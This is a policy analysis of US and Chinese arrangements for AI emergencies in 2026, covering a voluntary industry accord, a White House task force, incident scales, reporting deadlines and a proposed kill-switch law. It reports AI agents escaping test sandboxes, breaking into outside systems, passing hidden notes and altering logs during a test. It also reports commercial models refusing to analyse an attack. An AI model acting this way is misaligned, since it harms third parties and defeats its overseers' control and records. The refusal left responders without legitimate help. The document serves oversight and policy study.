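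## September to December 2026: the White House accord and the new AI task force

After several companies' AI agents broke into outside systems in the summer of 2026, President Trump asked the companies to police themselves. On September 29, he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX). "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for artificial intelligence and does not refer here to machines that outthink people. The same day, the White House announced an executive order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence".

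### Four steps inside each company

The accord runs to two pages and creates no new regulatory requirements. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of checks that each company should set up:

1. **Controls.** The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, both in training and in use. The controls should cover cyber, biological and chemical risks and keep models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways.
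2. **An internal team.** Its staff check that the controls and monitoring work and that the company fixes the problems they find.
3. **An external auditor.** An independent firm or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. **A board committee.** Independent directors receive reports from everyone above and make sure the company acts on them.

Under the accord, each AI company hires its own auditor, much as companies listed on American stock exchanges do. Securities law requires listed companies to have their accounts audited, however, and a separate board inspects their auditors. No law requires the accord's audits, and no government body is responsible for checking the auditors' work.

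The internal layers also depend on managers listening to staff. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball cites a New York Times report that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about its models' cybersecurity months before the Hugging Face attack. An independent board committee might have taken those concerns more seriously if they had reached it.

A company that breaks the accord faces no stated penalty. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", and according to its text, "it may make sense to codify" the steps into law over time. Consumer protection law might offer a partial remedy, since the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that mislead the public about their practices. The FTC could act against a company that falsely claimed to have hired an auditor, but probably not against one that admitted it had not.

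### No duty to report or to stop

None of the four steps requires a company to report an emergency to the government or to obey an official who asks it to stop a system. Suppose a signer's AI agent starts changing account balances at a bank that never bought it. The company's controls should catch the agent. If they don't, the internal team should find out why, the auditor may later examine the failure, and the board committee should make sure the company fixes it. The team, auditor and committee all report within the company. The bank and the government would hear about the agent only if the company told them, some other law required a report, or the bank noticed the changes itself.

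OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns the day before the signing, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). The accord leaves such decisions to the companies. They agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, but regular meetings are poorly suited to reporting an emergency. The United States and China had agreed the week before to establish a channel for handling AI-related incidents, but the accord's four steps include no equivalent between the companies and Washington.

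Amazon and Microsoft, which rent out much of the computing power that AI systems run on, are not among the accord's signers. If a customer lost control of an agent running in a rented data center, one of these two companies might be best able to cut it off.

Supporters present the accord as a first step, and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told reporters that "this is a start." Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, was skeptical of putting so much faith in self-policing when hacking incidents would have worse consequences as models improved. Rugaber and colleagues note that the companies were already taking some of the steps or had already promised to. The accord may therefore change less than a list of four new commitments suggests, though outside audits and board reviews could still give a company's safety staff more support.

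### The first deadlines

The accord had no dates until December 3, when the companies met Trump's new AI task force and agreed to some. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a Semafor report that describes the accord as nonbinding even with the deadlines. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

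| Deadline | What each company committed to |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance |

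The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could hire one on December 31, hold a board meeting in January and meet every deadline before the auditor has tested anything. But the White House published the list, so reporters can ask each company in January for its auditor's name. This puts mild pressure on the companies, though more than the accord did in September.

Faisal (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that the task force will now communicate with the companies through the Frontier Model Forum, an existing industry group. A single channel is convenient for discussing standards, but in an emergency officials would want to reach the engineers running the system directly.

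### Who runs the Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the task force, called the Super Intelligence Force, in a social media post on October 4. He had told reporters at the signing that about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise". Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who ran the Securities and Exchange Commission in Trump's first term, chairs the task force. Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are members, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026).

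The vice chairs are Emil Michael, the Defense Department's technology lead; Scott Kupor, whom Trump put in charge of the federal personnel office in 2025; and Andrew Ferguson, whom Trump made chairman of the FTC the same year.

Geller (2026) reported in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* that the task force's stated job is to "coordinate the federal government's engagement" with critical infrastructure organisations, AI companies and civil society groups. According to EconoTimes, it set up three subcommittees at its first meeting: one to work with private infrastructure operators, one to handle incident reporting and response, and one to deal with law enforcement.

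The task force has little publicly known legal basis. Like PPD-41, a social media post cannot give officials new power over private companies, and the task force does not appear to have any power of its own. Its members keep the powers of their offices. Bessent's department, for example, administers financial sanctions. The vice president's involvement could also get a reluctant department to act quickly in an emergency, but any order would still have to rest on the department's existing legal authority.

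### Working without CISA

CISA has been missing from the administration's public discussion of the task force. Experts warned that without the agency, the task force could struggle to work with infrastructure operators (Geller, 2026, *As the White House touts its AI task force*).

The concern is understandable because CISA leads federal work with eight of the 16 critical infrastructure sectors and runs the JCDC, while Clayton's office coordinates intelligence agencies. If an AI agent began changing chemical doses at water plants, somebody would have to find the affected utilities and tell their technicians what to disconnect. Clayton's office could help establish whether a foreign government was behind the agent, but a small water company would not normally turn to it for help.

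A task force that left CISA out of its planning might also discover during an incident that it needed CISA's approval to disconnect a civilian agency's system.

CISA's staff losses and stalled partnerships, however, came before the task force, and adding the agency to it would not reverse them. The administration also still gives CISA some role in AI security, as the agency helped write the main federal guidance on the subject that October.

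### Advice on test environments

CISA, the NSA and the Commerce Department's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (apparently the former CAISI) published the guidance in mid-October. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, called it the government's most detailed cybersecurity guidance on securing the sandboxes where companies test AI models.

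Some of it reads like a response to the summer's escapes. Companies should search their test environments for hidden ways for agents to leave each other notes or regain access later. They should also secure every layer around a model, including the software that connects it to tools, the computer it runs on and the wider network, so that a single failure does not let the model out.

The agencies also warn companies not to rely only on AI systems to watch other AI systems. Chris Painter, the president of METR, told Congress in October that leading developers did almost exactly that, because their tests produce more data than people can read. The guidance calls for both humans and AI systems to try to defeat the controls before a company relies on them, and for more work with outside auditors.

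The advice closest to an emergency power is for companies to write "shut down policies" stating when to take a model or test offline. Another recommendation is that executives be more personally involved in decisions to pause or restart a project, after hearing about the risks. That makes good sense for restarting, when there is time to think and commercial pressure to hurry. But it could do harm when pausing if an engineer had to wake an executive first. Colonial Pipeline's quick shutdown began with a control room supervisor.

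All of this is voluntary, so the guidance adds no new powers, but it could gain some force indirectly through lawsuits. Lawyers in a future case might cite it as evidence of what a careful company would have done. Duball reports that OpenAI already faces a class-action lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack.

### Encouraging banks and power companies to report

On November 12 the task force discussed how to get banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks. According to a Reuters report that EconoTimes summarises, members wanted operators to disclose attacks and vulnerabilities without worrying about legal consequences.

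The task force cannot remove that worry by itself. Officials might promise not to penalize a bank that reports an attack, but they cannot stop its customers from suing. Only a law can do that, and the main one, the 2015 Sharing Act, was about to lapse again. The talks produced no new rule or legal protection.

The task force was discussing how to encourage companies to report incidents, while another part of the government was preparing to require many of the same companies to do so. The 2022 reporting law will apply to them once its final rule takes effect, whether or not the attacker used AI. The rule might exempt some smaller operators, for which a voluntary scheme could still be worthwhile.

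Reports of attacks would not cover AI malfunctions, but a separate agenda item might. Michael described progress on national standards for AI developers that would cover how they report safety incidents and share cybersecurity information. Such standards could lead the companies best placed to explain malfunctions to report them. As of November 12, these were possible approaches that imposed no new duties.

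### Making AI a critical infrastructure sector

In August, the nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed making AI the country's 17th critical infrastructure sector. As Johnson reported, Terrence Kelly and Jessica Maksimov, who wrote the proposal, define the sector broadly enough to include model weights, data centers, specialised chips and the platforms that deliver AI to customers. They argue that many industries rely on a handful of models, so an attack on one model could spread through several sectors at once.

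Maksimov told Johnson that CISA should lead because it had the legal mission, experience with other sectors, and practice handling problems that cross industries. Two months later, the White House designed its task force in nearly the opposite way.

Designation brings federal services, many of them free, including help with incident response, security software and intelligence on current threats. It would not add any power to stop a model, but it could lead to compulsory reporting, because the 2022 law applies to companies in critical infrastructure sectors. The final rule would determine whether the law covered AI developers, some of which may already count as part of the information technology sector.

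Matt Hayden, a former assistant secretary of homeland security, expected the government to eventually cover at least the most advanced models, through a new sector or an existing one. He also predicted a bureaucratic fight over who would lead. The Treasury, Commerce and the director of national intelligence could all claim the job.

### The task force and a Cyber UCG compared

The five questions from the start give the task force and a Cyber UCG rather similar results on power and quite different ones on procedure:

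| Question | Cyber UCG | Super Intelligence Force |
|---|---|---|
| Who declares an emergency? | Agencies rate the incident on a published scale. White House committees or two agencies can then form a group. | No published threshold or procedure |
| Who leads? | The FBI, CISA and the intelligence director's office each lead one job. | Clayton chairs, with no published division of jobs |
| Who must report? | Nobody, under PPD-41 | Nobody |
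| Who can give orders? | Member agencies, under their own laws | Apparently the same |
| Who can carry them out? | Whoever controls the affected systems | The same, with direct ties to six AI companies |

The task force has some advantages. Unlike a Cyber UCG, it is a standing body, so it can plan before an incident. The Cyber Response Group can too, but it deals with cyber policy in general. Because the task force deals with AI, it could take up cases that PPD-41 probably misses, such as someone using a chatbot to plan a biological attack. Its members already know the people who run the largest developers.

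A Cyber UCG is better prepared than the task force for the first few hours of an incident, because its member agencies already know their jobs. The task force has a subcommittee on incident response but has not published a plan listing whom to call.

The task force and a Cyber UCG could also interfere with each other. If an AI agent shut down payments at forty banks, the Treasury and the FBI could request a Cyber UCG, in which CISA would lead the help for the banks. The task force could claim the same incident because it involved AI. Clayton would have a role in both, since his office leads intelligence support in a Cyber UCG and he chairs the task force. Both groups might call a bank's security chief on the same morning, but neither could order the agent's developer to switch it off.

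## 2024 to 2026: designs for a dedicated AI emergency plan

The Super Intelligence Force had not yet published its response plan, but it had several designs to borrow from. Since mid-2024, researchers had been working out what the government would need in an AI emergency, and most of them started from the country's existing cyber arrangements.

### An early design

Wasil and colleagues took their method from counterterrorism and pandemic planning, where officials must also prepare for events whose timing and form they cannot predict exactly. For each of their three scenarios (stolen weights, biological misuse and loss of control), they asked how the government would find out, what it could do, and where its arrangements would fail.

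They found three weak points. First, the engineers building a model would probably be the first to notice a dangerous ability in it, but the federal reporting rules of the time covered the results of formal safety tests, not what an engineer noticed partway through development. President Trump has since revoked the order behind those rules. Second, even if an engineer called Washington, the junior official who answered might not know whom to tell, and a senior official might not recognize the danger, because a report that a model has become very good at AI research can sound like good news. Third, there was no plan to follow even if the warning reached the right person.

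The authors proposed that officials regularly interview staff at the leading developers, perhaps every month. Government auditors would work inside the companies, as resident inspectors do at nuclear plants. A new preparedness office, modeled on the White House's pandemic office, would write plans with flowcharts, agreed triggers, and phone numbers for AI companies and cloud providers. The authors also wanted a staffed hotline, which could be as simple as putting trained people on the lines CISA and the FBI already run.

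In the loss-of-control scenario, the design would have the government halt development of the dangerous system within 48 hours, but no federal AI law gives anyone that power. The rest of the design requires less legal authority and would have been somewhat useful in July 2026. An auditor inside OpenAI might have heard about the June 27 alert, two weeks before the agents reached Hugging Face. But OpenAI's own responders saw that alert and let the test continue, and an auditor could have made the same mistake.

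### RAND's simulated crisis meetings

On July 30, 2025, the nonprofit research organisation RAND published *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025). The researchers found no clear threshold for when a loss of control incident should trigger an emergency response, and developers' safety policies did not share one either. They recommended that governments and developers agree on a definition and warning signs, and that governments consider mandatory reporting. They also doubted that firewalls and malware detection would be enough on their own, because containment might fail if an AI system took over significant resources before anyone noticed.

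Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), also at RAND, tested how officials might cope. *Infinite Potential* describes four two-hour sessions held over two months from spring 2025. Fifty people took part, 17 of them current or former government officials and the rest analysts. They played the part of the Principals Committee, the cabinet-level body that can order a Cyber UCG under PPD-41.

The session opened with a huge cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. Twenty-six people had died in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was responsible. The players found that almost everything depended on the answer:

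- If China had done it, they considered it an act of war and wanted to deter a move against Taiwan.
- If terrorists had done it, they wanted a broad coalition that included China.
- If an AI agent had gone rogue, they wanted China's help immediately to lock down networks and stop the agent from spreading.

The government could not easily mobilise against China and ask for its help in the same week. The players therefore looked for steps that made sense whoever was to blame, such as isolating data centers that the attacker might have compromised.

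In the second half, set a week later, the players learned that AI agents had carried out the attack on their own. The agents had spread around the world and were taking over factories. Every group wanted to strike back but did not know how. Their ideas ranged from cutting off a single data center to setting off electromagnetic pulse weapons, which destroy electronics over a wide area. One group realised that the agents had probably compromised the phone and internet networks it would need to coordinate a response.

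All four groups wanted a way to shut down only the riskiest machines, and doubted that the government had one. Officials would need to know which machines were in use and get help from the companies that made and ran them, including some abroad. Some players wanted physical off switches, since an attacker might disable a software one. Others worried about how such switches would affect security and civil rights.

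The players also wanted experts who could quickly analyze an unfamiliar AI model, most of whom, they noted, work for private companies. They wanted a back channel to the Chinese government, which the two governments agreed to set up in September 2026. Most of all, they wanted a plan written before a crisis began.

The sessions are better evidence of what experienced people would ask for than of what is likely to happen. RAND wrote a scenario in which the agents had already beaten the country's defenses, so players were bound to find them inadequate. But the attribution problem turned out to be realistic. RAND gave its fictional government a week to identify the attacker, and Hugging Face took about that long to learn that its intruders came from OpenAI.

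### Adapting the cyber bodies

CNAS's *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (November 2025) stays closest to the existing system. It argues that the AI Action Plan falls short of what the government needs and proposes ways to fill the gaps. CISA's revised playbooks would define an AI incident. AI developers would join the AI-ISAC alongside the infrastructure companies it was meant to serve. Agencies and companies would hold regular exercises, and a new board would investigate serious incidents.

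The authors also wanted officials to list in advance the legal powers they could use in each kind of emergency. Writing a new federal rule typically takes two or three years. The list would need frequent checking because powers expire. The main authorities in the Defense Production Act, which lawyers had considered among the more promising for AI, had lapsed by the time CNAS finished its report.

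Most of the design consists of sharing information and coordinating, with better preparation. It relies on compulsion mainly in two places. The new board could demand evidence after an incident, and the White House would have a plan ready for requiring information from developers if voluntary sharing failed.

In May 2026, Gruetzemacher addressed what responders should do to the AI system. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) had sorted loss of control by degree. Gruetzemacher built on that work and matched different kinds of incident to different responses.

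He recommends circuit breakers for accidents. Stock exchanges already halt trading automatically when prices fall too fast, and nuclear reactors shut themselves down when readings leave the safe range. If several hospital chains' AI purchasing agents began outbidding each other for the same drugs, a circuit breaker could freeze unusually large orders until people reviewed them. The breaker is meant for cases where the only problem is speed, so operators can reset it fairly soon. A breaker that fails should leave the system disconnected.

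If an AI system is working against its operators, officials would instead escalate in steps. They would start with a narrow measure, such as isolating one machine, and would need approval from more senior people before cutting networks or power. They would keep each measure in place until they had confirmed that the threat was gone.

Gruetzemacher sorts responses into three classes by how disruptive they are. Class 0 stays within a single data center. Class 1 restricts important infrastructure, such as groups of data centers or parts of the internet. Class 2 shuts down power and other essential systems on a wide scale, which he expects would cut billions of people off from food, water or medical care. He would reserve Class 2 for cases where humanity is about to lose control of its future.

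Circuit breakers are the most practical part of Gruetzemacher's design, since companies could install many of them now with little political difficulty. But he doesn't explain how responders would detect an incident and confirm what kind it is, which was the hard part in July 2026. OpenAI's agents left each other messages and tried to alter logs, as an adversary might, yet they were only trying to do well on a test. Gruetzemacher accepts that some cases overlap, but an official with an hour to decide would still have to choose between a breaker designed to be reset quickly and a measure designed to stay in place.

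### China's national plan

China revised its national emergency plan in February 2025, replacing the 2005 version. The new plan mentions AI security once (Zhengzhou Daily, 2025). *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) takes this mention to mean that the government now classes AI incidents with natural disasters.

That overstates it a little. The plan's list of things officials should monitor includes AI security, alongside subjects such as animal epidemics and unusual financial activity, as Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) correctly reports. Its separate list of the emergency types it covers includes cybersecurity, data security and information security incidents, but not AI incidents. If an AI agent wiped a hospital's records, the incident would probably have to count as one of those three types.

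The category may not matter much in practice, because the general duties are broad. An organisation involved in an emergency must act at once to control it and report truthfully to local authorities. Anyone else who learns of an emergency should report it too, for instance by calling the police. Local officials must immediately pass on anything that could become serious, however minor it looks. The plan forbids them to delay, falsify or conceal reports.

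China's command structure is also very different from PPD-41's, under which the FBI and CISA each keep control of their own people. China's central cyberspace office coordinates the response to cyber and data incidents. For the worst emergencies, national leaders can set up a single headquarters, and everyone who arrives at the scene takes orders from the commander there. The Chinese plan also requires regular drills, and the central government investigates the worst events afterwards.

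In September 2025, the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards issued a more specific guide. It covers generative AI services and sorts incidents into four severity levels, according to IAPP's *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*. MLex's *China issues emergency-response guidelines for AI-service security incidents* (2025) reports that the criteria include the importance of the service and its data and the size of the business losses. The guide deals with harmful content, data and network attacks. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* notes that the guide does not explicitly address the risks of the most advanced models, though its communication channels could eventually be used for them.

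Zhang and colleagues would build on this system by requiring developers to adopt frontier safety policies, in which a company decides in advance what it will do if a model reaches a dangerous level of ability. Once an emergency began, the developer would fix what it could, restrict access to the model inside and outside the company, and report to regulators. Cloud providers could cut off the computers the model was using, and the developer could call on pre-vetted experts from government or independent organisations. Afterwards, the company would hold a review to find out what went wrong, without punishing anyone.

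The authors say less about response than about prevention, and compare their main interest to fire-resistant buildings rather than fire escapes. But they do describe how many Chinese companies and local governments adopted OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, in early 2026. China's national computer emergency team warned that the agent might misunderstand an instruction and delete emails or essential business data. Central regulators restricted its use at government agencies and state-owned companies. The warning was about a malfunction with no attacker, which is the kind of incident that American information-sharing rules handle worst.

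### Deciding what counts

An American plan would need its own definition of an AI incident. The definition in PPD-41, which includes malfunctions, is a better starting point than the one in the JCDC playbook, but neither fits a case in which someone uses a chatbot to design a biological weapon.

CNAS (2025) suggests covering attacks on AI systems, attacks that use AI, and failures or misuse that could spread to critical infrastructure or threaten national security. The limit on the third category matters because small AI failures are common, and an emergency office that had to respond to all of them would have no time for other work. RAND lists agents that wiped companies' code, systems that falsely accused people, and chatbots that gave harmful advice.

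The definition should also include a system that its operator cannot stop, even if it has not hurt anyone yet. This is the main thing a cyber definition lacks. A company would recognise a hacker who has broken in as an intruder, even if the hacker has done nothing else, but it might not think to report its own product for running somewhere it shouldn't.

### A severity scale, with three examples

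PPD-41's scale rates an incident from 0 to 5 by its likely impact. An AI version could keep that range but also consider whether anyone can stop the system. In the illustrative scale below, responders score harm and control separately, then add the two scores.

| Points | Harm, now or expected soon | Control |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None outside the company running the system | The system has stopped, and its owner has confirmed this |
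| 1 | Customers or other organisations lose data or money | It is still running, but its owner can stop it |
| 2 | Lives are in danger or an essential service fails in one region | Its owner cannot stop it or cannot find every copy |
| 3 | The same, across the country | |

A total of 3 or more would bring in a federal response team, just as PPD-41's procedures for major incidents begin at level 3. Three invented incidents show how the scale would work:

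| Incident | Harm | Control | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hotel chain's AI agent cancels 9,000 bookings before staff switch it off | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A pharmacy chain's agent prints wrong doses on labels in one region. The chain could stop it but hesitates, because 400 pharmacies rely on it | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| An agent in testing copies itself to rented servers at three cloud companies. It has harmed nobody, but its developer cannot find every copy | 0 | 2 | 2 |

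The hotel can handle its own problem. The pharmacy needs help quickly, partly because patients have already taken the medicine home. If the chain then stops the agent, the total drops to 2, but those patients still have mislabeled medicine. The team should therefore stay until someone has dealt with the harm, in addition to stopping the agent.

The last result is too low. A cyber official using PPD-41's scale might rate the escaped agent even lower, at 0 or 1, because nothing has broken. Yet this may be the best time to act. Gruetzemacher describes a short period after an AI system escapes when it still depends on computers that responders can identify, before it has built up backups. The scale therefore needs an extra rule that rates an incident at least a 3 if the owner cannot stop the system.

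Gruetzemacher's classes would sort the cases differently because they measure the response required. The pharmacy incident would be class 0, since the chain can end it alone. The escaped agent would probably be class 1, because responders might have to shut down groups of servers at three companies. A plan could use both ratings, one to decide whom to alert and the other to decide how much to shut down.

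Misuse would still be awkward to score, because a developer can close the account of someone planning a biological attack but cannot take back the instructions that person has already read.

### Reporting by a deadline

Responders can rate an incident only if they hear about it. The cyber model is the 2022 reporting law, which sets a 72-hour deadline but still had no final rule in early December. AI-specific rules are further along in two states and the European Union. Zhang and colleagues give most of the deadlines below.

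| Rule | Status | Deadline | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's Senate Bill 53 | In force since January 1, 2026 | 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury; 15 days for other critical incidents | The state's Office of Emergency Services; urgent reports go to the police or another suitable authority |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | 72 hours | State authorities |
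| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary, but a way to meet binding duties under the AI Act | Two days for serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; five days for serious cybersecurity breaches | The EU's AI Office |

The choice of deadline could determine whether a report is due before or after an attack. On July 5, 2026, OpenAI found that its agents had taken over an internal service. A 72-hour reporting deadline starting that day would have expired on July 8, three days before the agents broke into Hugging Face, and a five-day deadline would have expired the day before the break-in. A 15-day deadline would have expired on July 20, after the attack was over and on the same day that OpenAI told Hugging Face about it.

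Probably none of these rules would have applied on July 5, when the trouble was still inside OpenAI. A federal duty to report would have to cover models that a company uses only internally, and near misses as well as damage. It should also start as soon as staff know that a system is out of bounds, even if they don't yet know why. The initial report could state only which system is involved, whether it is still running, and who can stop it. The company could send the explanation later, as organisations do under China's plan.

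It also matters which agency receives the report. California's emergency office can organise help for people in California, but CNAS argues that watching for national security risks is a federal job. Even if a developer meets every deadline, none of the three rules guarantees that CISA, the main federal response agency, will be told about an incident.

Companies will also want protection when they report incidents. Under the EU code, reporting an incident does not count as admitting fault. An American version could go further by extending the protections of the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 to malfunctions.

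### Who leads, and what they can see

PPD-41 assigns the FBI to pursue the attacker and CISA to help the victim. When an AI system fails, the company that caused the harm may also understand it best, so responders need people who can judge whether the company's explanation makes sense.

CAISI, which the administration appears to have renamed in 2026, is the obvious place to find engineers for an AI emergency. CNAS proposed giving it about $59 million, including $5 million for computing power, and 100 staff, 35 of whom would specialise in subjects such as hacking and biology. But CAISI tests models and has little experience of running an emergency. CISA has that experience but is short of staff. The least disruptive choice is probably for CISA to lead the response, with CAISI's engineers on its team, provided somebody decides this before an incident.

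Those engineers would need the developer's logs. The victim's records show most of what the intruder did in an ordinary hack, but when the intruder is an AI agent, the developer may hold more useful evidence, including the agent's instructions, its written reasoning and a record of every tool it used. RAND's players recognised that the government would depend on companies for this kind of information.

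CISA can use its subpoena power only to identify the owner of a vulnerable system, and the FBI needs a suspected crime to get a warrant. After the Hugging Face attack, outside researchers studied only the week that OpenAI chose. A legal right of access should cover the whole incident and require the company to preserve its records from the start. It would also need limits, because the logs can contain customers' private conversations and the developer's trade secrets. Developers would have to store the logs where their agents could not change them.

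### A team, drills and reviews

A Cyber UCG forms for one incident and then dissolves, but an AI response team should be permanent because its members would need to know the leading models before one failed. They would also need contacts at every large cloud company, a secure way to talk if the usual networks were unsafe, and AI models that would not refuse to analyse an attack. The leading commercial models refused to do this for Hugging Face. The packed equipment kits in the AI Action Plan would help at a victim's office, but much of the team's work would happen remotely.

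The two tabletop exercises that the JCDC ran in 2024 offer a model for drills, but their large weakness is that participants can agree a developer would shut down its model without testing whether the shutdown would work. OpenAI started shutting down its agents on July 19, 2026, and was still finding related versions of the model ten days later. A more useful drill would have a developer pick a model it no longer needed, switch off every copy, and time how long it took. CNAS suggests a loosely similar approach, in which the government would test AI companies' readiness much as regulators stress-test banks.

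The last part is a review of what went wrong, and the closest precedent is the Cyber Safety Review Board. In 2023 Chinese hackers got into American officials' email through Microsoft's cloud. That September, Microsoft published an incorrect explanation of the cause. The board investigated and reported in April 2024 that Microsoft's "security culture was inadequate" and that the company could have avoided the errors behind the breach, findings Microsoft was unlikely to publish about itself.

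The Cyber Safety Review Board's members were part-time, and it had no power to demand information, which companies became reluctant to share during its unfinished review of Salt Typhoon. CNAS therefore wants an AI Security Review Board with full-time members and subpoena power. Companies that cooperated would get some protection from lawsuits. The new board would publish as much as it could without revealing secrets, and CNAS wants the government to study near misses as well as disasters.

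Public criticism of that kind is hard to combine with the blame-free reviews that Zhang and colleagues recommend. An engineer who expects to see her mistake in a government report may say less about it. To avoid this, the rules could let the board criticise companies by name but keep individual engineers anonymous and bar regulators from using the engineers' interviews to impose penalties. The board would still have the logs to check if the company's account and the engineers' accounts disagreed.

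## Whether an AI response body should be able to order a shutdown

Hotlines, reporting deadlines and a trained response team would help officials find out about an AI emergency and advise the company responsible. They would help less if the company refused to switch its system off. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July 2026. It would give the Department of Homeland Security authority to issue orders to the largest AI companies. The bill was still in committee in late November. Lieu had just won a place in the House Democratic leadership and wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

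### The case for the power

An AI agent can do damage faster than a group of agencies and companies can agree on how to stop it. On July 19, OpenAI needed more than five hours to begin stopping its own agents, even though everyone who had to act worked for the company. Persuading a reluctant developer could take much longer. An order can be quick. In June, Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply with the Commerce Department's letter, according to *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules*, an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane.

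But those 90 minutes began only after officials had heard about the flaw, assessed it and written the letter. An order saves time only when officials know what to stop, and in July they did not know.

A developer also bears only part of the harm its system does, and it loses revenue if it stops the system. Criminal law does little to change this. The main federal hacking statute requires prosecutors to prove that a defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised, and nobody at OpenAI had told the agents to break into anything. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Leonard Bailey, who used to run the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, would not bring a charge over such a hack under current law. Elimu Kajunju, a technology attorney, told Johnson that a company could plead ignorance the first time but not after several incidents. Anthropic's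 own review found three cases since April in which Claude models had entered outside companies' systems, according to *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026).

Companies have other reasons to stop. OpenAI faces a class action over the Hugging Face attack, and some businesses now ask AI vendors for a contractual right to shut a system off, according to TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs* (2026). These pressures are weaker when the victims have no contract with the company and may not know whose agent harmed them.

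The simplest argument for the power is that no coordinating body has it. A Cyber UCG, the JCDC and the new task force can ask a developer to shut a system down but cannot require it. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a nonprofit that supports Lieu's bill, told Computer Weekly that no law guarantees that developers are able to shut their systems down. After OpenAI's slow shutdown in July, requiring developers to maintain a working off switch looks valuable even if officials never order anyone to use it.

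Anthropic, the only company to have received such an order, wrote in its June statement that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a process that is set out in law, transparent, fair and based on technical facts. Much of the disagreement is therefore about who decides and on what evidence.

### Fewer warnings

Companies may tell officials less if a warning can lead to a shutdown. The June order seems to have begun with a warning from Amazon, whose researchers had found a possible way around Fable's safeguards, according to an article posted by the Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat. Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026) worry in *The Next Mythos Moments* that executives who discovered dangerous biological abilities in their next model might now hesitate to approach the administration. Officials would then have less time to prepare.

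The cyber evidence on whether an agency's powers discourage companies from reporting incidents is thin and points both ways. Objectors to the 2018 reporting rule for electricity companies predicted that it would discourage voluntary reports, but nobody appears to have published figures showing whether it did. Colonial Pipeline called the FBI before CISA, even though the FBI can search and arrest people and CISA cannot, so a powerful agency does not always deter victims. But Colonial was plainly a victim, and a developer reporting its own AI agent has more to fear.

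OpenAI was not forthcoming about its agents' escapes in May, even though there was no shutdown law and the government had not yet ordered any model offline.

The best reply is to make reporting compulsory, so that failing to report carries a penalty too. That works only if the definition of a reportable incident is hard to avoid. Electricity companies reported no incidents in 2016 under a narrow mandatory rule, and a developer that feared a shutdown order would have a strong reason to interpret its duties narrowly. An emergency office could keep reports from the staff who issue fines, as the electricity sector's center does, but it could hardly keep them from the official who might need to order a shutdown.

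### Halting the wrong system

A mistaken shutdown could stop a hospital from reading scans or a bank from making payments. Spencer Fane reports that more than 80 cybersecurity executives signed a letter calling the threat from Fable 5 overstated. Maldonado expects careful buyers to respond to the June shutdown by splitting work between vendors and hesitating to use the most capable American models for critical tasks. She considers this a drawback, though a hospital with a second supplier would also cope better with an outage that the government didn't cause.

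Officials could reduce the damage by ordering something milder than a shutdown. Lieu's bill lists options including slowing a system down, disabling one of its abilities, suspending particular accounts, and moving users to an earlier version. When Mythos 5 returned, only roughly 100 vetted American institutions had access at first, and Maldonado takes this as proof that a narrower remedy was available in June. She would have given Anthropic a fixed period to repair the flaw privately before the government escalated. This approach works much better for a flaw that nobody has exploited than for an agent that is already deleting records.

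### Abuse of the power

An administration could use a shutdown order, or the threat of one, against a company it disliked. Because the Defense Department had already designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February, some observers speculated that the June order singled the company out, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). The suspicion is unproven, but the government's secrecy about the order made it hard to dispel. Lieu himself joined a bipartisan group of House members who asked Commerce what risk it had seen.

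Supporters can reply that officials already have a power they can abuse, and that a law with a stated test and a right of appeal would make abuse easier to challenge. This is persuasive only if the new law replaces the improvised use of export controls. Lieu's bill does not address export controls, so an administration that could not meet the bill's test might send another letter from the Commerce Department.

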